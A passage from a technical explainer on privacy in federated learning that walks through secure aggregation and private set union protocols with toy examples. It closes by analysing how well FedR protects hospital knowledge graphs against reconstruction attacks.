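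4. The server sends out a list of the clients whose updates arrived. Each client on the list signs it, and the server passes the signatures around.
5. Each client checks that at least $t$ clients signed the same list. It then sends its shares of the individual seeds of clients on the list and of the masking secrets of clients that are missing. The server removes the masks.

Clients need two keys because the server rebuilds the masking secrets of missing clients. If the same secret also protected the shares, the server could decrypt every share those clients had received.

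The signatures in step 4 matter only if the server is malicious, because a malicious server could send different lists to different clients. Suppose there are 100 clients and $t = 51$, so each client accepts any list with at least 51 names and treats up to 49 others as missing. The server can vary the missing names so that 96 clients are each missing from 51 lists, while the other four appear on every list. It then has enough shares to rebuild the masking secrets of the 96 and compute the sum over the remaining four. The signatures prevent this by ensuring that all clients work from the same list.

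### The formal guarantee

Bonawitz and colleagues prove security by simulation. The server's *view* is everything it receives during the protocol, together with its own internal state. They show that an efficient program, the simulator, can use only the sum of the surviving clients' updates to produce a fake view that no efficient test can tell apart from the real one. Anything the server can work out from the real messages, it could therefore have worked out from the sum.

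In the toy example with pairwise masks, the simulator gets the sum, 24, and has to invent three messages. It picks two at random, say 61 and 90, and sets the third to 73 so that the total is 24 modulo 100. The real messages were 32, 3 and 89, which have the same total. The masks make every list with that total equally likely, so nobody could tell which list came from real clients. The rest of the proof replaces the protocol's other ingredients one by one with harmless substitutes, such as encrypted zeros in place of encrypted shares, and shows that nobody could notice any of the swaps. If fewer than $t$ clients send their updates, the simulator doesn't need the sum.

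The simulator is given the sum, however, and the theorem does not limit what the sum reveals. In a singleton row, the sum is one client's values plus everyone else's zeros. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) changes the protocol so that the server gets the total for an entry only if enough clients contributed to it.

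The guarantee depends on the threshold $t$, on how many clients collude with the server, and on whether the clients' keys are genuine.

Against a malicious server with $c$ colluding clients among $n$, the condition is

$$2t > n + c.$$

It comes from counting signatures. To use two different lists, the server needs $t$ signatures on each, so $2t$ in all. Honest clients sign once and colluders can sign both lists, which makes at most $n + c$ signatures. A higher $t$ makes cheating harder, but it also means that more clients have to stay until the end. For 100 clients, the figures are:

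| Adversary | Lowest safe $t$ | Clients that may drop out | Honest clients in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious server alone | 51 | 49 | at least 51 |
| Malicious server and 33 clients | 67 | 33 | at least 34 |

If $c$ of $n$ clients collude and nobody drops out, the server can subtract their entries and learn the sum of the other $n - c$. In the toy example, if client 2 reveals its 12, the server learns that the entries of clients 1 and 3 add up to 12. If other clients drop out too, the sum is only guaranteed to include $t - c$ honest clients. This weakens protection most in small federations. In the attack that Zhang and colleagues ran on FedE, one of three clients colluded. Under secure aggregation, the server would have learned the sum of the other two clients' tables, and the condition requires $t = 3$, so no client could have dropped out.

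Clients need genuine keys because the server relays everything. If clients could not check keys, the server could make up 99 clients, send their keys to the one real client in the round, and receive all of that client's shares. It could then rebuild both kinds of mask, whatever the threshold. The theorem therefore assumes a public key infrastructure, a trusted registry that ties each key to a client. Without one, clients have to trust the server to pass on the keys honestly in step 1. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues accepted this for phones, which have no such registry, in an earlier version of the protocol (*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, 2016). They argued that the code for this step is small enough for outsiders to audit. Hospitals that know each other can exchange keys directly. A registry of phones helps only if the server's operator cannot register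 invented phones.

The theorem guarantees privacy but not a correct total. A malicious client can corrupt the total by sending entries far outside the agreed range, or bad shares. Armadillo, a system by Ma and Karthikeyan (2025), limits such clients to misreporting their own values within a set range.

### Fewer partners

In the 2017 protocol, every client exchanges keys and shares with every other client, so each client's work grows with the number of clients in the round. *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) has each client set up pairwise masks with only a small set of neighbours, and only those neighbours hold its shares. The number of neighbours grows with the logarithm of the number of clients.

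Clients that share a mask are neighbours, and the network they form must stay connected. Suppose there are four clients, and the only pairs that share masks are 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The masks cancel within each pair, so the server learns the sum of each pair's updates. A larger network can split in the same way if enough clients drop out or collude. Each client also needs enough honest neighbours, because its neighbours together can unmask its update.

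Random networks meet both requirements with few links. Bell and colleagues consider 10,000 clients, of whom 5% are corrupt and 5% drop out. In their protocol, each client needs to communicate with only 3% of the others. If the server handles the keys honestly, this guarantees that it can recover a client's update only as part of a sum with the updates of at least 5,000 other clients.

The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee against a malicious server. In *Flamingo*, Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023) point out that such a server can divide a round's clients into large groups and learn the sum of each group's updates. If a fifth of 5,000 clients are corrupt and another fifth drop out, the server could learn two sums instead of one.

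### A committee that removes the masks

Training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, and in both of these protocols clients must set up new secrets for each round. If client 3 drops out of round 1, the server rebuilds client 3's masking secret. If client 3 then returned in round 2 with the same secret, the server would already have its pairwise masks and would get its individual mask as part of the normal procedure.

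Flamingo never lets the server rebuild a long-term secret. Each pair of clients keeps one secret throughout training and derives a new seed from it for each round. A client encrypts that round's seeds and sends them with its masked update. If a client drops out, the server needs the seeds from that client's neighbours, which work for that round only.

The server cannot decrypt the seeds by itself. It needs a small random committee of clients, called decryptors, who hold shares of the key. All other clients send one message per round and can then disconnect. The decryptors sign a list of which clients are online and which are offline, as in step 4 of the 2017 protocol, and compare their lists. They refuse to continue if too few clients are online or if the network of neighbours has split, which prevents the server from dividing the round into groups. Clients can work out who their neighbours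 are from a public random string, without asking the server.

The guarantee now depends on fewer than a third of the committee's decryptors being corrupt or offline. If that holds, the server learns only a sum that covers at least a fraction $1 - \delta - \eta$ of the round's clients, where $\delta$ is the share that drop out and $\eta$ the share that are corrupt. If a fifth drop out and a fifth are corrupt, the sum in a round of 5,000 clients covers at least 3,000 of them.

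The safety of a small committee depends heavily on the fraction of clients that are corrupt. If 10% are corrupt, more than a third of a random 40-member committee (14 or more members) will be corrupt about once in 54,000 draws. If 20% are corrupt, this happens about once in 50 draws. A system that expects many corrupt clients therefore needs a larger committee, and dropouts make the odds worse.

*Fluent* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shortens the exchange further. Its decryptors send encrypted shares that the server can open only if the decryptors agree on who dropped out, so the protocol no longer needs a separate step to compare the lists.

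### Clients that speak once

Flamingo's clients each send one message per round, but the system has to fix the participants in advance so that they can work out their neighbours. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) considers a service that phones join whenever they are idle. At ten phones a second, it takes over 15 minutes to gather 10,000, and by then the first ones may have left. Pairwise masks don't suit this setting because a phone cannot share a mask with a partner that hasn't arrived yet.

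In Willow, each client encrypts its update with its own fresh key instead of using pairwise masks. It sends the server the encrypted update, along with the key encrypted so that only a committee can read it. The server can add up the encrypted updates and the encrypted keys without decrypting them. In the toy example, let the keys be 61, 35 and 88. The clients send 7 + 61 = 68, 12 + 35 = 47 and 5 + 88 = 93, which add up to 8 modulo 100. The server also adds up the encrypted keys and asks the committee to decrypt only the total, which is 84 modulo 100. The server subtracts this total from 8 to get −76, which is 24 modulo 100, the sum of the three updates.

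The protocol needs no repair step when clients drop out, because a client that sends nothing is missing from both totals. The committee's work doesn't depend on the size of the model, because the keys themselves are short even when the updates are long.

Adding encrypted keys together creates a new way to cheat. Suppose a fourth client colludes with the server to expose client 3. It takes the encrypted keys of clients 1 and 2 and, without knowing either key, computes an encryption of −61 − 35. If it submits this as its own key, the keys total 88, which is client 3's key, and the server can recover the 5 from client 3's message. Willow therefore requires each client to prove that it knows the key it encrypted, using a zero-knowledge proof, which does not reveal the key.

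A malicious server could also ask the committee to decrypt a single client's key. To prevent this, a group of verifiers checks that the total includes each contribution once and covers enough clients. Willow needs an honest majority among the decryptors and among the verifiers, and neither group as a whole may collude with the server. The contributing clients need no registered keys. This makes Willow much easier to run with phones, but it also lets the server fill a round with its own clients. Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest differential privacy as a remedy.

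Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2024), in *OPA*, have the committee speak only once too. Their protocol uses a generator $G$ with the property that

$$G(s_1 + s_2) = G(s_1) + G(s_2),$$

apart from small rounding errors that the encoding absorbs. As an illustration, let $G$ multiply a seed by the public numbers 3 and 7. The seeds 9 and 4 give the masks (27, 63) and (12, 28), and their sum, 13, gives (39, 91), which is the sum of the two masks. (This $G$ would be useless in practice because anyone could work out the seed from a single entry of the mask.)

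Each client masks its update with $G$ applied to its own seed and splits the seed into shares for the committee. Shamir's shares can also be added. If the shares of two secrets lie on two lines, the sums of the shares lie on a line whose value at 0 is the sum of the secrets. Each committee member adds up the shares it received and sends the server a single number. The server rebuilds the sum of the seeds without getting any individual seed, applies $G$ to that sum, and subtracts the result from the sum of the masked updates.

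The same counting argument as before applies when a server sends different lists to different committee members. A committee of $m$ members, $t$ of them corrupt, can give at most $m + t$ answers for two lists. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou require more than half that number to rebuild a sum, so the server cannot rebuild sums for both lists. Their protocol tolerates fewer than a third of the members being corrupt or absent.

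| Design | Who removes the masks | What each ordinary client does | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz et al. (2017) | all clients in the round | takes part in every step | $2t > n + c$; genuine keys |
| Bell et al. (2020) | each client's neighbours | takes part in every step, with few partners | limited shares of corrupt and missing clients; genuine keys |
| Flamingo (2023) | a committee that serves for several rounds | sends one message per round | under a third of the committee corrupt or absent; genuine keys |
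| Willow (2024) | a committee with a setup phase | sends one message at any time | honest majority in the committee and among the verifiers |
| OPA (2024) | a committee that can change every round | sends one message per round | under a third of the committee corrupt or absent; authenticated channels |

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Researchers disagree about how much privacy the one-message designs provide. The abstract for a protocol called TACITA (International Association for Cryptologic Research [IACR], 2025) argues that Willow and OPA let the server manipulate the aggregation, and so offer differential privacy at best, not full privacy. This fits Willow, whose designers concede that a malicious server can leave honest clients out of the sum and add fake ones. It is harder to reconcile with OPA, whose thresholds are meant to tie the committee to a single set of clients.

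Other recent work changes the committee's workload. In *Lighthouse*, Garg, Kavousi and colleagues (2026) keep communication between the server and the committee constant. *DisAgg* instead increases the committee's work by having a small group of clients add up the updates, on the grounds that OPA's cryptography is too heavy for both clients and server.

A second server can also replace the committee, as long as the two servers do not collude. This used to require two organisations with large computing resources. *Heli* (Lehmkuhl, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) assigns nearly all of the work to one server, so it should be easier to find an independent organisation to run the other.

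These designs are mostly for large numbers of phones. For their hospital system, Rajabi and Toorani built on the neighbour design of Bell and colleagues and tested it with 10 to 70 clients. Hospitals run permanent servers, so it matters less to them whether a client sends one message or five.

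## How does private set union hide which rows a client holds?

Clients need a common list of rows before secure aggregation can add up their updates. The shortest list that works is the union of their index sets, which contains every row that at least one client in the round holds. For 100 Taobao users with 100 goods each, the union has at most 10,000 rows.

Niu and colleagues point out that leaving out the rows no client holds does not reduce privacy. If the clients sent the whole table, the sum for each of those rows would be zero, and the server would conclude that nobody holds it.

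It is hard to compile the union without sending the server the clients' index sets, which amount to browsing histories or lists of patients. Hashing the item numbers with a public function gives clients little protection, because the server can hash all two billion goods the same way and compare the results.

### What each party learns

Private set union (PSU) gives the parties only the merged list. Kolesnikov, Rosulek and colleagues define it in *Scalable Private Set Union from Symmetric-Key Techniques* for a sender with a set $X$ and a receiver with a set $Y$. The receiver learns $X \cup Y$, and the sender learns nothing.

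Suppose the sender is a hospital that lists asthma, gout and lupus, and the receiver is one that lists asthma and diabetes. The receiver learns the combined list of asthma, diabetes, gout and lupus. By removing its own entries, it can tell that the sender has gout and lupus. It can't tell whether the sender also has asthma, because PSU hides only which entries the two hospitals share.

Private set intersection (PSI) does the reverse. The receiver would learn that both hospitals list asthma and would learn nothing about gout or lupus.

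Most PSU protocols treat list lengths as public, so the receiver can work out the size of the overlap, which here is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. Parties who want to hide this can pad their lists to an agreed maximum length.

In principle, PSI can also produce a union. Each party lists every possible item it does *not* hold, the parties intersect these lists, and the items missing from the result form the union. Gao, Nguyen and Trieu, in *Toward A Practical Multi-party Private Set Union*, reject this approach because it is far too slow when there are many more possible items than actual ones. A Taobao user, for example, would have to submit nearly two billion goods. Dedicated PSU protocols were about 30 times slower than PSI for a long time, until Piske and Trieu (2026), in *Is PSI Really Faster Than PSU?*, matched PSI's speed for sets of up to about a million items.

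### Testing one hidden item

Suppose the sender has a single item. The receiver should get the item if it doesn't already have it. Otherwise, the receiver should learn only that it already has the sender's item, not which one it is. Kolesnikov and colleagues combine two tools to do this.

The first is a reverse private membership test. The sender inputs one item and the receiver inputs its set. The receiver learns whether the item is in the set, and the sender learns nothing. An ordinary private membership test gives the answer to the party with the item, which suits PSI but in PSU would reveal the overlap to the sender.

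The second is oblivious transfer, in which the sender offers two messages and the receiver picks one. The receiver learns nothing about the other message, and the sender doesn't learn which one the receiver picked.

The membership test can use a polynomial. Say the receiver holds items 2 and 5. It picks a secret number, 7, and sends the sender

$$P(x) = (x-2)(x-5) + 7 = x^2 - 7x + 17.$$

The sender puts its own item into the polynomial. If the item is 5, the result is 7, which is the secret number, whereas an item of 3 gives 5. The sender doesn't know the secret, so it can't tell whether it has a match. The two parties then run a private equality test, from which the receiver learns whether the sender's result equals the secret.

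This simple version is unsafe because a sender with item 5 can solve $P(x) = 7$ and get 2 and 5, the receiver's whole set. The receiver therefore has to mask the polynomial.

The parties use an oblivious pseudorandom function to hide which rows a client holds. The receiver gets a key that turns any item into a random-looking number. The sender gets the number for its own item but not the key, and the receiver doesn't learn which item it was.

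Let the numbers for items 2, 3 and 5 be 4, 6 and 1. The receiver now chooses a polynomial that equals 7 + 4 = 11 at item 2 and 7 + 1 = 8 at item 5, which gives $P(x) = 13 - x$. A sender with item 5 computes 13 − 5 = 8, subtracts 1 and gets the secret, 7. A sender with item 3 computes 13 − 3 = 10, subtracts 6 and gets 4. The sender can no longer solve for item 2, because it doesn't have that item's number, 4.

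The parties finish with an oblivious transfer, in which the sender offers its item and a dummy. The receiver takes the item if the test showed it was new, and the dummy otherwise.

### From one item to a whole list

Repeating this for every item the sender holds would take about a trillion comparisons if each side had a million items. To reduce that number, both parties use the same public hash function to sort their items into small bins. An item that both hold lands in the same bin on both sides, so they only need to compare items in matching bins.

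Binning also leaks information. If the test finds a match in bin 12, the receiver learns that the sender holds one of the few items the receiver has in that bin. Kolesnikov and colleagues prevent this by having both parties fill their bins with dummies, which also count as matches.

Suppose each bin has four places and one of the receiver's bins contains asthma. The sender's corresponding bin might contain gout, lupus and two dummies, or gout, lupus, asthma and one dummy. The receiver sees two new items and two matches in both cases.

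Researchers have disagreed about whether fast private set union protocols leak too much by letting the receiver learn how many items are new before it receives any of them. Jia, Sun and colleagues objected to this leak in *Scalable Private Set Union, with Stronger Security*, and Tu, Bai and colleagues (2025) designed more efficient protocols to avoid it. Pu, Gao and Trieu (2026) reply in *Malicious Private Set Union with Two-Sided Output* that the objection was never well defined and that the supposedly stronger guarantee is equivalent to the standard one. That seems right for a receiver that follows the protocol to the end, because it can count the new items once it has them.

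### Why pairs of clients are not enough

One way to handle more than two clients is to run the two-party protocol several times. Suppose hospital A's set contains asthma, hospital B's contains asthma and gout, and hospital C's contains gout and lupus. A runs the protocol with B and receives gout, then runs it with C and receives gout and lupus.

A now has the correct union, but it also knows that gout came from both B and C and that lupus came from C. The union alone would not have shown A who contributed an item or how many hospitals hold it. If A added gout to its own list before the run with C, it would receive only lupus from that run, but it would still know that lupus came from C. Gao and colleagues note that a hospital whose list has nothing in common with the others' would reveal its whole list and be identified as the source.

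Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Party Private Set Union Without Non-Collusion Assumptions*, present two protocols that avoid both leaks. One of them works on encrypted items, with A as the leader who receives the union:

1. Each hospital creates its own key. They combine the public halves into one encryption key, so that decryption needs all the hospitals together.
2. B and C encrypt each of their items.
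3. C checks each item against B's list in a membership test that splits the answer. B and C each get a random-looking bit, and the two bits differ if B has the item and match if it doesn't. Neither hospital can read the answer from its own bit.
4. C and B run an oblivious transfer. C offers the encrypted item and an encrypted dummy, in an order that depends on its bit, and B's bit determines which one it picks. B receives the dummy if it has the item and the item if it doesn't, but cannot tell the two apart.
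5. B changes the appearance of the encrypted message without changing its content and sends it back to C. C cannot tell either whether it now holds an item or a dummy.
6. B and C each do the same with the leader, A, which keeps the encrypted results.
7. A shuffles the results and sends them to B. B removes its layer of encryption, changes the messages' appearance, shuffles them again and passes them to C, which does the same and returns them to A. A removes the last layer and throws away the dummies.

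In the example, B's asthma entry becomes a dummy because A has it, and C's gout entry becomes a dummy because B has it. A ends up with gout, lupus and two dummies in random order. Each item new to A appears once, however many hospitals hold it, and the shuffles hide which hospital it came from.

The protocol keeps these secrets even if all hospitals but one collude. Earlier fast protocols failed if the leader colluded with another party, and Dong and colleagues found that the first version of Gao and colleagues' protocol had this flaw too. Suppose A and C collude and both have asthma. In that version, A received a scrambled value for asthma, computed with B's secret key. C received the same value if B did not have asthma and a random number if B did. A and C could compare their values and learn whether B had asthma. Gao and colleagues fixed this by removing this step, which turned out to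 be redundant.

Later work has kept the same protection against collusion while letting the parties work in parallel. *PULSE* (Gao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a speedup of 1.9 to 3.6 times with eight parties.

These protocols suit a few hospitals better than a large number of phones, because every pair of participants has to interact and nobody can decrypt the results if one key holder drops out.

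### A union from secure aggregation

Niu and colleagues wanted a private set union that would work on phones, which communicate only through the server and often drop out. Secure aggregation already handles both problems, so they computed the union as a sum.

Each client first records its items in a Bloom filter, a row of positions that all start at 0. Several public hash functions assign positions to each item, and the client sets those positions to 1. If any of an item's positions is 0, the item is certainly absent from the filter.

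In a toy filter with positions 0 to 9, item $x$ gets two positions, the last digit of $x$ and the last digit of $3x + 1$. Item 2 gets positions 2 and 7, item 4 gets 4 and 3, and item 9 gets 9 and 8. Client 1 holds items 2 and 4, and client 2 holds items 4 and 9.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1's filter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
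| Client 2's filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the filters | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Client 1, randomised | 0 | 0 | 58 | 17 | 91 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Client 2, randomised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 5 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 0 | 0 | 58 | 81 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 70 | 5 |

If the server received the plain sum in the third row, it could find the union, but the 2s at positions 3 and 4 would also show that two clients hold item 4. The clients therefore replace every 1 with a random number before secure aggregation and leave the zeros unchanged. From the last row, the server can tell only which sums are zero. As with the masks in secure aggregation, a sum that includes a random number is itself random, so the server can't tell that two clients contributed to the 17 at position 4 and only one to the 58 at position 2.

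The random numbers at a position can also add up to exactly 0, in which case the server wrongly concludes that nobody holds the items there. In the toy example this happens to one occupied position in 100. With a modulus of $2^{32}$, it happens to about one in four billion.

The opposite error is more common. Item 7 has positions 7 and 2, and both are occupied because of item 2, so the server adds item 7 to the union although neither client holds it. For a filter with $\beta$ positions, $h$ hash functions and $\varphi$ items in the union, the chance of such a false positive is about

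$$\left(1 - e^{-h\varphi/\beta}\right)^h.$$

Here $e^{-h\varphi/\beta}$ is the chance that a position is still empty after the clients have recorded all the items, and a false positive occurs when all $h$ positions for an absent item are occupied. The clients have to choose a filter length that suits the whole union, since everyone's items end up in the same sum.

For 10,000 items, a filter with 240,000 positions and 17 hash functions has a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. At that rate, a server that checked all two billion goods would wrongly add about 20,000, twice the number of real items. Niu and colleagues therefore have the server divide the goods into blocks. Each client marks the blocks that contain its items, again with random numbers, and secure aggregation adds up the marks. With 100,000 blocks of 20,000 goods, clients would mark at most 10,000 blocks, so the server would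 check at most 200 million goods and wrongly add about 2,000.

Cryptographers tend to count false positives against a protocol. *Multi-Party Private Set Operations from Predicative Zero-Sharing* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves protocols with non-negligible false positives out of its comparison. In federated training, a false positive does little harm, because the clients download a row they don't need and send back zeros. A row missing from the union would be worse, because a client that holds it would have nowhere to put its update.

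### What the union itself discloses

The server sees every item in the union, no matter how few clients hold it. In Niu and colleagues' scheme, the server sends the union to all the clients still in the round, so they see it too. This matters little for an entry such as asthma, but if the list includes patients' names and only hospital B has treated Maria Lindqvist, the server and every other hospital can read her name. PSU hides that the name came from B, but someone who knows where she lives could guess.

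A client that colludes with the server makes it easier to guess which hospital holds an item. If there are three hospitals and A gives the server its list, the server can remove A's items from the union, and each remaining item must come from B, C or both. If C also colludes, the server can remove C's items too, and everything left is B's. A PSU protocol that is secure against collusion by all but one of the clients does not prevent this, because the colluders use only the union and their own lists.

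With two clients, each can remove its own items from the union and see every item that only the other holds, without colluding with anyone. The protocol hides only which of its own items the other also holds. For hospitals, this is nearly the opposite of the protection they need, because the items that only one hospital holds include its patients.

A client may still learn the overlap by choosing its inputs carefully. *Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a participant who follows every step of a PSU protocol can recover the whole intersection in two runs. Two runs could be enough because hospital A could enter half of its list in the first and the other half in the second. If it leaves out asthma and asthma still appears in the union, the other hospital must have it. A could even enter only dummies and receive the other hospital's complete list in a single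 run. With many clients, A would learn only that some other client has the item. Federated training gives clients many chances to do this, since Niu and colleagues compute a new union in every round.

### Parties that break the protocol

The guarantees of Kolesnikov and colleagues and of both multi-party protocols hold against honest-but-curious (usually called semi-honest) parties. Malicious security also covers parties that depart from the protocol.

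In the two-party protocol above, the receiver should take the dummy whenever the membership test finds a match, but a malicious receiver can ignore the test and take the item every time. It then gets the sender's whole list, including the overlap, and the sender can't notice because oblivious transfer hides the receiver's choice.

Protection against malicious parties used to require heavy general-purpose cryptography. Pu and colleagues present the first practical two-party protocol that is secure against malicious parties and gives both the union. They also show that a small change protects one of the fastest semi-honest protocols against a malicious sender. Their protocols take 1.1 to 2.4 times as long as the most efficient semi-honest ones. Dong and colleagues' multi-party protocols and PULSE still rely on every party following the protocol.

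The Bloom-filter union inherits secure aggregation's protection against a server that deviates from the protocol, but a single malicious client can make every item appear to be in the union by writing random numbers in every position. Clients then end up sending the whole table.

Malicious security also does not stop a hospital from leaving out half of its list. A protocol can force the parties to compute the union correctly from the lists they enter, but it cannot check that those lists are complete.

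## How well did the two defences work together on knowledge graphs?

FedR runs private set union once to build a list of relations, and secure aggregation in every round to add up the relation embeddings. Zhang and colleagues designed it to replace FedE, whose shared entity table made their reconstruction attack possible.

### The algorithm

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, take part. A and B hold facts that use the relations "treats" and "diagnosed with", while C holds facts that use "treats" and "enrolled in trial".

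1. The server and the hospitals run PSU over the relation names. The server receives the combined list of three relations, gives each one a random row, and sends this relation table to everyone.
2. The server picks the clients for the round. Each of them trains on its own triples, which changes its entity rows as well as its relation rows.
3. Each client keeps its entity rows. It sets the relation rows it doesn't hold to zero and enters the whole relation table into secure aggregation, along with a flag for every relation, which is 1 if the client holds it and 0 if not.
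4. The server receives the sum of the tables and the sum of the flags. It divides one by the other, row by row, and sends out the result for the next round.

| Relation | A | B | C | Sum | Count | New row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| treats | (0.6, −0.4) | (0.7, −0.4) | (0.8, −0.1) | (2.1, −0.9) | 3 | (0.7, −0.3) |
| diagnosed with | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0, 0) | (0.4, 1.2) | 2 | (0.2, 0.6) |
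| enrolled in trial | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.2) | (−0.5, 0.2) | 1 | (−0.5, 0.2) |

The server sees only the last three columns. It needs the counts because C's zeros in the middle row are padding, and dividing that row by 3 would give (0.13, 0.4), which is too small. Every holder of a relation has the same weight in the average, so a hospital with ten "treats" triples affects the row as much as one with ten thousand.

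Sending a full table is impractical for two billion goods but easy for relations. The FB15k-237 benchmark has 237 relations, so a full table with 128 numbers per row has about 30,000 numbers. By comparison, one client's entity table in the five-client version of the benchmark has 1.7 million.

Zhang and colleagues cite the two-party protocol of Kolesnikov and colleagues for the PSU step. If the server ran that protocol with one hospital after another, it would start with an empty list and receive hospital A's complete list in the first run. FedR therefore needs a multi-party protocol or a union computed through secure aggregation.

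### How much the attack still recovers

The server can infer almost nothing about the underlying facts from a relation row alone. If "treats" is (0.7, −0.3), a drug at (0, 0) and a disease at (0.7, −0.3) fit it, and so do a drug at (5, 5) and a disease at (5.7, 4.7). Zhang and colleagues therefore had to give the server extra information before they could measure anything. It received everything that one colluding client knew and all of the victim's entity rows, without names, although FedR clients never send those rows. Secure aggregation and private set union were both off.

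These are the results on FB15k-237 with three clients and TransE:

| | FedE | FedR, neither protocol | FedR, both protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities recovered, first victim | 96.9% | 1.5% | 0 |
| Entities recovered, second victim | 96.9% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Triples recovered, first victim | 73.8% | 0.35% | 0 |
| Triples recovered, second victim | 73.9% | 0.22% | 0 |

On the other two benchmarks, without the protocols, the server recovered at most 0.22% of entities and 0.10% of triples.

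Nearly all of the improvement thus comes from sharing relations instead of entities, before any cryptography is applied. The attack on FedE relied on clients starting each round from the same entity rows. In FedR, each client trains its own entity rows, and an earlier draft by Zhang and colleagues attributes the attack's failure to rows for the same entity usually differing between clients. Sharing the relation table does not make these rows converge, at least under TransE. If hospital B added the same vector to all its entity rows, the differences between tails and heads would not change, and neither would the scores. Hospital A could therefore have asthma at (1, 2) and B could have it at (8, −3) while both use the same row for "treats".

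The attack's 1.5% success rate is low, but it is about 200 times the 0.007% that a server would get by guessing at random among roughly 14,000 entities. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this remaining leakage.

The zeros in the last column differ from the other results because they seem to rest on the protocols' guarantees. Zhang and colleagues write that FedR has no privacy leakage once both protocols are on, but they describe no attack on the sums that could have produced these figures. The reasoning seems to be that a server that never sees one client's table cannot run an attack that starts from one. This argument has a gap, because both protocols act only on relations, while the server named 1.5% of the entities by comparing the victim's entity rows with the colluder's. A server that still had those rows would still name 1.5% of the entities, and a server without them, which is the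 realistic case, would have failed even without the protocols.

The published code is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Its GitHub description, *Federated Learning on Knowledge Graphs* by taokz, covers the reconstruction attack and federated training for six models but mentions neither PSU nor secure aggregation.

The experiments show that FedR's choice of table works, but they do not measure what the protocols add. In principle, the protocols hide each hospital's own version of the non-zero rows, which plain FedR would show to the server, and therefore also hide which relations each hospital uses.

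### What the counts reveal

In most of the experiments, PSU had no differences between clients' relation lists to hide. Zhang and colleagues distributed triples at random, and the benchmarks have few relations, so nearly every client received some triples for each one. In the five-client split of FB15k-237, every client holds all 237 relations. In WN18RR, which is drawn from the dictionary-like database WordNet, every client holds all 11, even with 20 clients. In these splits, the server can infer each client's list from the union alone, and the count for each relation equals the number of clients.

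PSU has a substantial role only on DDB14, a disease database. Its five clients hold 12.8 relations on average with a standard deviation of 0.84, so the individual counts must be 12, 12, 13, 13 and 14.

The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues built for FedE are the opposite extreme. They divided the relations among the clients and gave each client all the triples for its relations. With three clients, each holds 79 relations on average, and 3 × 79 = 237, the total number of relations, so no two clients share one. If FedR ran on this split, every count would be 1 and every sum would be a single client's row. Secure aggregation would hide which client sent the row but not the values in it.

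Real hospitals probably fall somewhere in between, with all of them recording "treats" and a few relations belonging to only one hospital. In the example above, the row for "enrolled in trial" is C's exact row, and the server knows this because the count is 1. FedR's flag totals reveal how many clients hold each relation, which PSU had protected.

A count can also reveal who holds the relation, because FedR adds up the flags again in every round and the server picks the participants. Suppose clients A, B and C take part in one round and the count for "enrolled in trial" is 1. If only A and B take part in the next round and the count is 0, C holds the relation. The server can learn this while following the protocol and without a colluding client.

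Sampling clients also creates singleton rows that the full federation doesn't have. Chen and colleagues ran their ten-client experiment with five clients per round. If two of ten clients hold a relation, a random sample of five contains exactly one of them 56% of the time.

Mismatched names make the problem worse. PSU compares names exactly, so if client A writes "treats" and client B writes "is used for", the union contains both, each with a count of 1. The survey *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) still presents FedR as lowering both leakage and communication, but adds that such methods assume clients have already aligned their entities and relations. FedR does not address how to align them privately.

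An exposed relation row probably does little harm, since the server has no entity rows to combine it with. The server does learn that one hospital records a type of fact that no other participant records, and sometimes which hospital it is. That may already be public for a relation such as "enrolled in trial", but it may not be for one that links patients to a disciplinary inquiry.

The leak also has no benefit, because when only C holds a relation, the average is just C's row, which the other hospitals have no use for. FedR could add up the flags first and leave out every relation with a count of 1, without any loss to the hospitals. The per-element protocol of Suimon and colleagues, which withholds totals with too few contributors, would be a more general way to do this. A threshold of two contributors would not be enough against collusion, because either holder can subtract its own row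 and find the other's.

### Would the protocols have protected FedE?

Zhang and colleagues compared FedR with a version of FedE that has no cryptography, but FedE could use the same two protocols. Its server already averages entity rows with the same formula, a sum of rows divided by a sum of 0-or-1 flags. Unlike FedR's server, it holds every client's flags unencrypted, because the clients send it their entity lists at the start. PSU could replace that step, and secure aggregation could add up the rows and the flags.

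This would stop the server attacks of Zhang and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues as published, because the server would no longer have an individual victim's entity table.

It would not make FedE as safe as FedR. The server would still get the averaged entity table, in which all clients' rows are aligned, and the union would reveal which entity each row represents. If hospital A colludes by sharing its relation rows, the server can subtract warfarin's row from thrombosis's row in the averaged table, find that the result resembles "treats", and conclude that some hospital's graph says warfarin treats thrombosis. With three hospitals, that means B or C, unless A also has this fact.

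The two protocols would protect entities held by only one client less well than shared ones. If patient 17 appears only at hospital B, the count for that row is 1 and the sum is B's own row. The union would also contain patient 17's name. The protocols would hide each hospital's contribution to the row for asthma fairly well, but that row needs little protection. Tests on FB15k-237 with three or five clients would hardly show this weakness, because each client there holds more than 90% of the entities. FedR avoids the problem by keeping each client's entity table local. Under FedE, curious clients would also still receive the averaged table.

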